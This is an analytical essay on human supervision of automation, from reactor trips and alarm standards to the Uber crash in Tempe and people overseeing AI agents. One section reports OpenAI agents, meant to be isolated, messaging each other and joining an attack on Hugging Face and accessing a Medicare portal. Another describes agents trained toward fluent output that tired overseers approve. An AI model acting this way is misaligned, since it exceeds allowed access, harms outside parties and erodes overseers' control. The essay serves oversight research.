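Chemical companies usually do a rougher calculation called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often an upset will occur and multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. They customarily assume a 0.1 chance that an operator's response to an alarm will fail, and use that figure only if the operator has a clear instruction and enough time.

Human error is part of the reason. The figure matches THERP's estimate for ten minutes, though the two are not fully independent evidence, since both draw on the judgement of a small profession. The equipment is another part, because the alarm normally runs through the same control system that may have caused the upset. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a safeguard in an ordinary control system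 to a factor of ten. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, accepts claimed failure probabilities as low as 0.01 for specially designed alarms but advises against going lower, however simple the action.

A plant could hardly prove a better figure from its own records. Under the standard Kim and colleagues used, a claimed failure probability of 0.01 requires 69 upsets handled without a failure. A plant with one upset every ten years would need 690 years to record that many.

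In a plant that has one upset every ten years, the operator might fail one time in ten and the automatic trip one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one upset out of 1,000, and the plant has an accident on average once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose half of the trip's failures come from its sensor, so the sensor is stuck at a normal reading in one upset out of 200. If the alarm uses the same sensor, both the alarm and the trip fail in those upsets.

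| Arrangement | Chance that an upset becomes an accident | Years between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip have separate sensors | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | 0.0055 | About 1,800 |
| They share a sensor, and the operator answers every alarm | 0.005 | 2,000 |
| The controller uses the sensor too, and its failure causes one upset in ten | About 0.1 | About 100 |

Sharing the sensor makes accidents more than five times as frequent. It also means the operator's skill makes almost no difference, because in nine out of ten accidents no alarm sounds. In the last row, the stuck sensor both causes the upset and disables the two safeguards, and the true accident rate is 100 times the rate the engineers calculated. An operator who checked other readings could still catch the fault, but the customary credit for operators covers only their response to an alarm.

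### Rules on time, trips and alarms

If operators diagnose faults badly in the first minutes, designers can make the plant safe without their help during that time. Nuclear engineers do this with a no-action period, during which the plant must stay safe even if the operators do nothing. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) summarises guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that automatic systems should handle foreseen events alone for 30 minutes. This is meant to stop operators jumping to conclusions, but they must still be able to follow what the automation is doing.

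In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* call for automatic protection against faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets the same 30 minutes in its reference levels for existing reactors and asks designers to justify relying on operators any sooner. American practice has been less uniform. Safety analyses for older boiling-water reactors assume that operators take no action for the first ten minutes after a major loss of coolant, and an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets criteria for how much time designers must allow before relying on an operator.

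On the handbook's curve, a failed diagnosis is 100 times less likely after thirty minutes than after ten. The simulator results suggest that extra time helps less with confusing faults. A no-action period also doesn't prevent operators from acting. At Three Mile Island, nobody needed to touch the emergency pumps in the first five minutes, but the operators cut the flow anyway. After that accident and Chernobyl, according to Lackman and Söderlund, the industry tended to reduce operators' ability to stop automatic safety functions. At a Swedish plant they visited, operators could not intervene in most of these functions, which prevents both mistaken and justified overrides.

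For events too fast for any operator to handle, Appendix A to Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations requires a protection system that starts automatically before the fuel is damaged. It also requires that adequate protection remain if any part shared between control and protection, such as a sensor, fails. For process plants, IEC 61511 similarly requires companies to assess whether their safeguards are independent. Bainbridge also advises automating the shutdown wherever stopping is cheap.

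The one-in-ten credit also assumes that the operator can hear one alarm among the others. Under EEMUA 191, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after an upset is manageable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, gives similar figures. It lists about 150 alarms a day per operator as likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most one person can manage, and it recommends that no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain over ten alarms. Both documents are voluntary, though regulators use them as benchmarks of good practice.

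These limits are based more on surveys and experience than on experiments, and they are less strict than they look. If every alarm took ten minutes to handle, as the one on the invented shift did, an operator receiving one every ten minutes would have no time for anything else. The 1% allowance permits about seven hours of alarm flood a month. Floods happen during serious upsets, so a plant can meet the standard on average and still leave its operators overwhelmed on the few occasions when the risk calculation depends on their response.

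### Reactors that claim to need nobody

Some designers of small reactors extend the no-action period from minutes to days. SSM's 2026 report, written by consultants at the Swedish firm Risk Pilot, quotes NuScale's claim that its design needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident it was designed to withstand. GE Hitachi makes a similar claim for its BWRX-300. The consultants take these claims to mean only that the safety case does not rely on operator action. Someone will probably still have to top up the cooling pools and check that the automatic systems have started, and operators will have to step in if those systems fail.

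American staffing rules were written for plants that depend on operators. Section 50.54(m) of the federal regulations requires at least two senior operators and two other operators for a single running reactor. Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024, would replace the fixed number with a staffing plan that each applicant justifies by analysing what people at that plant must do. Operators could work under a general licence if the applicant shows that the plant can meet its safety limits without any human action and that credible human errors can't disable the safety features. The company would then train and test them under an approved programme, and the NRC wouldn't examine each one.

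That last condition will be hard to demonstrate, because it covers everyone who touches the equipment. Analysts divide human errors into those made before an upset, such as leaving a valve closed after a test, those that cause the upset, and those made in responding to it. Human reliability analysis has concentrated on errors in the response. The Swedish report forecasts that the balance will shift towards the earlier errors as reactors come to depend on automatic and passive systems, and SSM repeats this conclusion in its summary. The forecast is based on a literature review and expert interviews. Very few small reactors are running, and the consultants found little public information about how companies plan to operate the rest.

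### Moving the error to designers and maintainers

Automatic protection may not make a plant safer if it only moves human error from the control room to the workshop and the design office. In the worked example, if technicians leave the trip switched off after one test in 100 and nobody notices until the next test, the trip is unavailable for an extra 1% of the time and accidents become twice as frequent. Testing more often would reveal broken parts sooner, but it wouldn't reduce this 1%, because technicians could forget to switch the trip back on after each extra test too.

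Maintenance work has advantages over a takeover. Technicians are rarely racing a rising temperature, a colleague can check the valve an hour later, and an indicator can show that the trip is off. A designer has months to find a mistake. Moving the risk of error from operators to maintenance or design is therefore often an improvement, since a crew may have only six minutes to avoid a mistake. But the resulting errors last longer, because a wrong trip setting can affect every upset until someone corrects it, while an operator's mistake affects only one.

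One maintenance mistake could also spread across many small reactors. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) reports discussions with a small group of specialists about likely working arrangements. One arrangement was a mobile team that maintains reactors at several sites. Such a team may know each site less well, work on the wrong one of several identical units, or repeat the same error everywhere. Suppose each of twelve reactors has a 1% chance of a badly set trip. If twelve separate teams set the trips, all twelve will practically never be wrong at once, but if one team copies its settings from site to site, the chance of that happening could approach 1%.

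The Swedish consultants add that operators who no longer run the plant have fewer chances to make up for hidden errors, such as the closed feedwater valves that an operator found at Three Mile Island. Lackman and Söderlund describe a clearer case of operators making up for a failure, at Forsmark in Sweden in 2006. A short circuit outside the plant knocked out part of the plant's backup power, and two of the four diesel generators failed to connect automatically. The control room lost many of its readings, including the position of the control rods. The operators connected the generators by hand after 22 minutes. Investigators later concluded that if all four had failed and nobody had acted within eight hours, the core would most likely have melted.

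Lackman and Söderlund chose their cases because operators had helped, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often operators help. They are more useful for showing designers what made the rescues possible. At Forsmark, the operators could connect the generators manually. At Vandellòs in Spain, a turbine fire in 1989 destroyed the compressed-air supply to most of the valves, but each valve had a handwheel. A safety case that takes no credit for operators gives a company no reason to pay for handwheels or for people who know which ones to turn.

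## People supervising cars and AI agents

Designers of nuclear plants try to keep a plant safe for the first 30 minutes after a fault without help from its operators. The designers of the self-driving cars Uber was testing in 2018 relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies within seconds. People who supervise AI agents usually have longer to respond, but the screen may show no sign that anything is wrong.

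### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had been driving for about 19 minutes. A test driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

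| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
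| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Braked |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, and never detected that she was walking across the road. It reported no faults during the trip.

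Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. In terms of signal detection theory, it had raised the software's cutoff and was counting on the driver to catch what the software then missed. But no sound alerted her when the delay began. Bainbridge had written 35 years earlier that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, but Uber relied on the driver to respond to this one.

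The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Based on the Tempe police's estimate of how hard it could brake on that road, it could have stopped in about 22 metres, a distance it covered in little more than a second at 70 km/h.

The NTSB ruled out driver fatigue, drug use and inexperience. Nineteen minutes is also rather short for a vigilance decrement to explain the crash. The driver chose to watch television, so she resembles the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom more than Mackworth's volunteers, who were trying to see the signals. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her behaviour fits Moray and Inagaki's strict definition of complacency unusually well, since no good monitor would look away for five seconds while the car covered 100 metres.

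Uber had also removed two other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while its competitor Cruise used two. A second person could have watched the road, as the spare crew member watched the wall display at Halden, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch a television show for long.

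Uber could have caught the habit earlier because it had video of its drivers. It rarely checked the video, so nobody knows how many other drivers were looking at their phones. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which is encouraging, though the engineers knew about this crash when they wrote it.

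### How fast drivers take over

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking control from automated cars. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were quicker in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them to take over.

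The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time. If the car had sounded the alert when it first detected Herzberg, an average driver would have taken control more than two seconds before impact, about twice the time needed for full braking. A driver holding a phone might have taken longer to take over.

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so three seconds isn't a fixed human limit. An experiment in which emergencies develop slowly will produce slower takeovers than one with sudden emergencies. A fast response may also be the wrong one, such as swerving into another lane. These experiments usually measure time from a warning, as the THERP diagnosis curve does. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how drivers respond when they have to notice the danger unaided, as the driver in Tempe did until the last fifth of a second before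 impact.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. Before taking an action, some agents show an approval prompt, which is a request for a person's permission. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

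A 97% approval rate isn't enough to show that users are careless, though it may look that way. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and two users each approve 97% of commands, rejecting 300. One, who is perfectly careful, might reject the 10 dangerous commands and 290 that are harmless but unhelpful. The other rejects commands at random and will stop a dangerous one only about once in every 33,000 prompts. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person should approve.

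Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of Claude Code's proposals for how to do a task. They are evidently willing to say no, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it only to ask for a change. The 97% figure also leaves out people who have turned the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

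A test with a known right answer gives better evidence of careless approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

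Most of the testers probably weren't reading the prompts, since people who are paying attention should notice an obvious signal. They had little reason to read them, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Yin and colleagues' incentive model predicts that people make little effort when they lose nothing by a mistake. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

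The drop from 17% to 5% resembles a vigilance decrement, but the late group may have included more careless testers from the start, because people who click quickly through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner. Five in six testers missed the command even early in a session, which suggests that time on watch was the smaller part of the problem.

Real users change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasts about 45 seconds.)

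Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the rise would happen even if nobody watched more closely, because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing and have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for many reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

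The Decoder, a technology news site, took the same figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without one. To judge whether experienced users supervise well, researchers would also need to know whether people interrupted the turns that were going wrong.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. These questions work a little like an alarm, alerting the person when the agent is uncertain, but they can't help when the agent makes a mistake without showing uncertainty.

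### Work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch such mistakes. They asked 36 people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic Python skills, to complete two rounds of three short programming tasks with an AI agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that made the built-in checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

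They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the faults that made the checks fail.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in only 40 did they examine a risk that came from the task's own requirements. One program, for example, had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Some of Manzey and colleagues' students had likewise opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

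So the hard part was often deciding what to check. Roth and her colleagues described monitoring in Canadian nuclear plants the same way. Programming knowledge helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped them fix the missed defects, because repairing a defect takes time too.

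They improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. Ordinary users who see weeks of good work may learn not to suspect one. There was a hint of this in the experiment, where people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

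Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% isn't a general rate. A third of the programs had silent defects, which is probably far more than users of a good agent meet, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. On the other hand, one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and a professional whose own product might fail would have more reason to look.

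Expert scientists also have trouble judging an agent's finished work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes a team at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance its result fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the error only by auditing how the agent had worked.

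Such audits can be slow. Passi and Singh give the example of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about half an hour to follow how they answered this simple question.

A person watching an agent work can catch an error before it spreads, but needs to know which signs matter. The lead researcher at the laboratory checked a graph of how a fly's left and right front legs moved. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This quick, well-chosen test would not reveal every mistake. Two programming languages used there start counting from different numbers, and an agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong video frame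 while the graph still looked right.

The laboratory team ran its agents and reviewed the results and records afterwards instead of watching continuously. The graph therefore illustrates what a person might look for during a run, but it is not evidence of how long anyone could keep looking.

The scientists could also steer an agent by giving it instructions and limits before it began, but they disagreed about how much of the method to specify. With short instructions, the agent made more of its own assumptions, some of them wrong. Detailed instructions could contain so much of the scientific thinking that success no longer showed what the agent could do. Writing out every step also uses up the time that delegation was meant to save, which is a problem for someone who just wants the work done. The cases show why oversight is difficult, but Passi and Singh don't report how often any of these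 methods caught errors.

### Incidents that came to light late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026 during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Any contact between the agents was a sign that something was wrong, so a person would not have needed to read every item, which would have taken eight days without a break at ten seconds each.

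These dates show a delay, but not what the people responsible were watching. Someone may have followed only the test scores, or seen the messages and misunderstood them, or nobody may have had the job of watching. If nobody was watching, the incident is evidence about how OpenAI organised the work, not about human vigilance. The agents were supposed to be isolated, which may also have given people a reason not to look for contact between them, much as the light at Three Mile Island gave the crew a reason to think the valve had closed.

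In another incident, which took longer to discover, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The company learned of it in August. A plant operator would normally have seen the physical effects of a fault in that time, whereas access to a website may leave only a log entry.

Known delays probably understate the problem because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. Like accident reports, they also leave out cases where supervision worked, so they can't give a detection rate.

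### How far the comparison with a plant holds

Agents are often easier to stop safely than industrial plants. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, but a user can often pause a coding agent and lose only time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where stopping does little harm should therefore suit many agents.

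Anthropic's own AI model classified the actions for that estimate, and 0.8% of a million actions is still 8,000. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Pausing an agent also doesn't recall a sent email or retrieve copied data.

Supervision is harder when the system acts quickly. In the hypothetical night shift, an hourly check would have caught the creeping valve. But if an agent acts every five seconds and its user checks every ten minutes, it takes 120 actions between checks. At Anthropic's average rate, about one of those will be irreversible. Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, but the user will see the harmful ones too late to prevent them.

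One person may also supervise far more AI agents than an operator would supervise reactors. Looking at each of 1,200 agents for ten seconds would take three hours and twenty minutes. Agents built on the same model may share a weakness, so several can make the same mistake at once, as twelve reactors might if one maintenance team copied a wrong setting to all of them.

A plant's alarm limits stay the same, but whether an agent's work is right usually depends on the task. Ignoring refunds was an error only because the instructions said to subtract them. Companies can set fixed limits on some actions, such as deleting a live database, and designers have proposed many such controls. But the fruit-fly analysis broke no such limit, and its answer was within the accepted range.

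Errors that look like good work also occur outside AI, as with the flat level reading at Toledo. But plant operators can check a misleading reading against another instrument or against physical laws. Software often has no such independent check unless somebody builds one. Several participants in the Python experiment asked the agent to test its own program. This is like connecting an alarm and a trip to the same sensor, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

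Approval prompts also make poor alarms, because most appear when nothing is wrong. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Hundreds would be close to the American alarm standard's limit of about 300 alarms a day for one operator, although a prompt takes less time to handle than an alarm.

The studies of AI agents are mainly about noticing errors. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to understand code they hadn't written, so they were out of the loop much like an operator after a quiet night, but they weren't ten minutes from a reactor trip. An engineer who discovers that an agent is deleting a company's live data has to stop it, work out what it has already changed and decide what to restore while customers are still using the system. That is much closer to the reactor operator's job at four in the morning, but none of these studies tested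 people in that situation.

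## Trials of remedies

Automatic trips and no-action periods reduce how much a plant's operators have to do. Other remedies leave the job unchanged and try to make people better at it. Researchers have tested some of these on volunteers and a few on licensed crews, but many proposals for people who supervise AI agents still rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

### Handing control back

Letting people run a process now and then might help if they lose track of it because automation runs it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before returning them to automation.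 In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups left the automation on throughout.

All participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given a spell of manual control caught significantly more afterward. In a review of adaptive automation (automation that changes how much it does as conditions change), the NRC puts the improvement at about 66% and notes that the participants were not professionals. If this is a relative gain, and people began near the 33% that Parasuraman's volunteers caught in 1993, they would have reached about 55% and still missed nearly half of the failures.

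The ten minutes of manual control ended 50 minutes into a 90-minute experiment, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last longer than 40 minutes. The control groups also had no change of task, and any change may have helped, as a 30-second interruption did for people watching Mackworth's clock. A group that rested for those ten minutes would have shown whether manual control helped more than a break. The NRC had found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures when it wrote its review.

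In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) later pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest gain on safety-related measures. The average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. This evidence is weak because the figures are rounded and many of the measures were awareness scores, not recoveries from real failures.

The timing of handovers also affects how well people perform. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but worked harder. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car better when it handed over at fixed, predictable times than when it handed over because they had looked away from the road. Handovers triggered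 by inattention may come when the driver is least ready.

Periods of manual control also reduce routine performance somewhat. In the simulated chemical plant at Idaho, people working by hand handled changed orders less well than full automation did. A plant would therefore want to schedule manual practice for times when a small upset would do little harm. The NRC reports that NuScale planned to have its operators occasionally perform some normally automated tasks by hand, but gives no results.

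Designers can also leave the person one part of the task permanently. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator, watch a set of lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target, but the pilot had to confirm the choice and fire. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster in this condition than when the computer did the whole attack, even though they had more to do. Confirming a target is similar to answering an approval prompt, but the pilots had only six targets in six minutes, so the experiment can't show that prompts keep people alert when hundreds arrive in a day.

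### Breaks and rotation

Both long breaks and very short ones helped in laboratory studies of vigilance. Resting for half an hour after each half-hour of watching requires twice as many people, whereas resting for thirty seconds in every five minutes takes up only a tenth of the watch.

Those extra people could watch together instead of taking turns. Over Mackworth's two-hour watch, participants missed an average of 24% of the signals. If regular rests kept everyone at the level of the first half-hour, they would miss 16%. If two people both watched for the full two hours and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same signal only about 6% of the time. The real figure would be higher because misses are partly related. A faint signal is hard for everyone, and each person may count on the other to see it. Still, a manager who can afford a second person should consider both taking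 turns and watching together.

Rotation has another drawback in a control room, which is that the incoming operator may not know what happened earlier. The Toledo night shift suffered because nobody told them about a closed outlet. On the invented night shift, a colleague who took over at two o'clock would have found the cooling valve 70% open. He might have asked why, or he might have taken 70% as normal because he hadn't seen it at 45%. The vigilance experiments don't show which is more likely, because volunteers watching a clock hand had no history to pass on.

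### Planted faults

Airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare and measures how well screeners detect them.

Signal detection theory predicts that planting fake faults helps observers catch many more real ones. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a real fault, d′ is 3 and the observer treats all errors as equally bad. An ideal observer catches 21% of the faults. If planted faults raise the total to one case in ten, and she can't tell them from real ones, she lowers her cutoff for reporting a fault and catches 78% of both kinds. But she also raises about 16 false alarms for each real fault she catches, and a tenth of the cases she examines are fakes.

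Real people probably gain less than an ideal observer would, because they seem to adjust less to rarity, as in Wolfe's baggage experiment. That experiment varied how common ordinary targets were, so it doesn't show what happens when people know that most targets are fake.

The case for planting faults to measure detection is stronger. If an operator catches 80 of 100 planted faults, her true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 70% and 90%. Serious real faults are too rare at any one site to provide such an estimate. The estimate does not cover faults that nobody thought to plant, which may matter most.

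Planting false signals also works better in some jobs than in others. A screener can hold a suspicious bag until it's clear that the gun was a planted image, but a reactor operator who believes a planted reading may shut the plant down. Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures would make operators lose trust in the computer applies here too.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

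During the night shift, the controller opened a valve, which hid a blocked strainer. A display that showed the valve's movement beside the temperature would have exposed the problem hours earlier. Human factors researchers call this kind of visibility "transparency", a confusing term because engineers in other fields use it for technology that works so smoothly that nobody notices it.

The second kind can be dangerous when the system errs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses MCAS, an automatic flight-control function involved in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The paper cites emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers deliberately designed MCAS to work without drawing the pilots' attention.

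Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that make automation visible. They concluded that these displays bring the expected benefits when the automation works at the level of individual components. In their third experiment, the automation took over the steps of a procedure, and the benefits did not reappear. They therefore advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

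One possible reason is that there is little to show about a controller besides its target, the reading and the valve position, while a program working through a procedure also has a plan, a history and reasons for its next step. Showing all of this gives the operator more to read. The aid that van der Kleij and colleagues built to point out changed readings had a similar drawback, since it raised workload when there had been no interruption.

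The best-known design model for military decision aids is a guide to showing people what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning and colleagues found that displays based on it improved performance in some experiments but not in others. The effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and designers had interpreted the model so differently that it was hard to say what each experiment had tested.

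Another approach is to show operators the process instead of the automation. "Ecological" displays make physical relations visible, such as the balance between liquid entering and leaving a vessel, which the operators at Milford Haven had to work out for themselves. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested such displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator and reported a "marked advantage" for the displays. This is some of the most relevant evidence for any remedy, because the participants were professionals and the study concerned events they did not expect. The approach suits systems that obey physical laws, but most of an AI agent's work has no equivalent of liquid flowing in and out.

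### Practice for unfamiliar faults

The NRC review says that simulator experience of automation failures helps operators deal effectively with "any failures". That is a strong claim, because trainers can't simulate the hardest failures, which are the ones they haven't thought of.

One experiment in the review offers partial support. Trainee operators ran a simulated methanol plant, some mainly by hand, some mainly with high automation and some with varying levels of automation. Those in the last group understood the role of the automation best. But taking over requires more than understanding, and the NRC doesn't report how well they recovered from a fault they had never seen.

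Practice clearly helps with faults that people meet repeatedly, as it did with the pump faults at Idaho. A single encounter may not be enough, since some Halden crews that had closed the block valve once were slow to do so the next time. A better trial would train one group on many different faults and another on a few faults repeated many times, then test both on a fault neither had seen.

Simulator training is expensive because it takes a whole crew off shift. One day a month uses about 5% of a crew's working days. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a company needs to know how much the training improves the crew's handling of faults that the programme doesn't cover.

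### Remedies for people who supervise AI agents

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI agents consists of either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee these agents in real settings.

Anthropic's coding study used a planted command to measure whether testers read their prompts, but it did not test whether planting errors would make them read more carefully. The Python experiment came closer to testing a remedy. Participants did better after learning how their first three programs had done, but everyone received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

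In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) condense Bainbridge's argument to "Oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate demanding work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion, so they gradually lose the abilities they need to catch the agent's mistakes. People who learn a job while using an agent may never acquire those abilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) raises the same concern and calls for long-term investment in overseers' skills.

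This claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper that reports no trial. It relies on developers' own accounts, research on skill loss among users of AI, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is different from overseeing an agent, and reduced connectivity during an easier task may not mean any lasting loss. Manzey's students kept their diagnostic skill as long as they went on checking the aid, though they worked with it for only two hours. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and compare them with similar people who do the same work without AI.

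Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve output that is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce more such output. Overseers then have even less reason to read closely. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it.

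Breaks have the best support of their proposals, although the evidence comes from people watching simple signals. Regular work without AI resembles the ten-minute manual spell, but it is meant to preserve skill over years, and none of the 35 studies in Johnson's analysis measured long-term retention. Rotation could spread fatigue among several people, but it would have the same handover problems as any shift change.

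Deliberate friction means making people think before they approve. An overseer might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like a system less if it reduces their overreliance on it. People may also avoid the friction, as some Claude Code users already do by turning off the approval prompts. Answering a one-minute question on each of 300 prompts a day would also take five hours.

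Another proposal is to monitor the overseers. If they spend less and less time on each review while approving as much as before, they may have stopped paying attention. They may also have become quicker with practice, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors could distinguish inattention from the other explanations, because only an inattentive overseer should start missing them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

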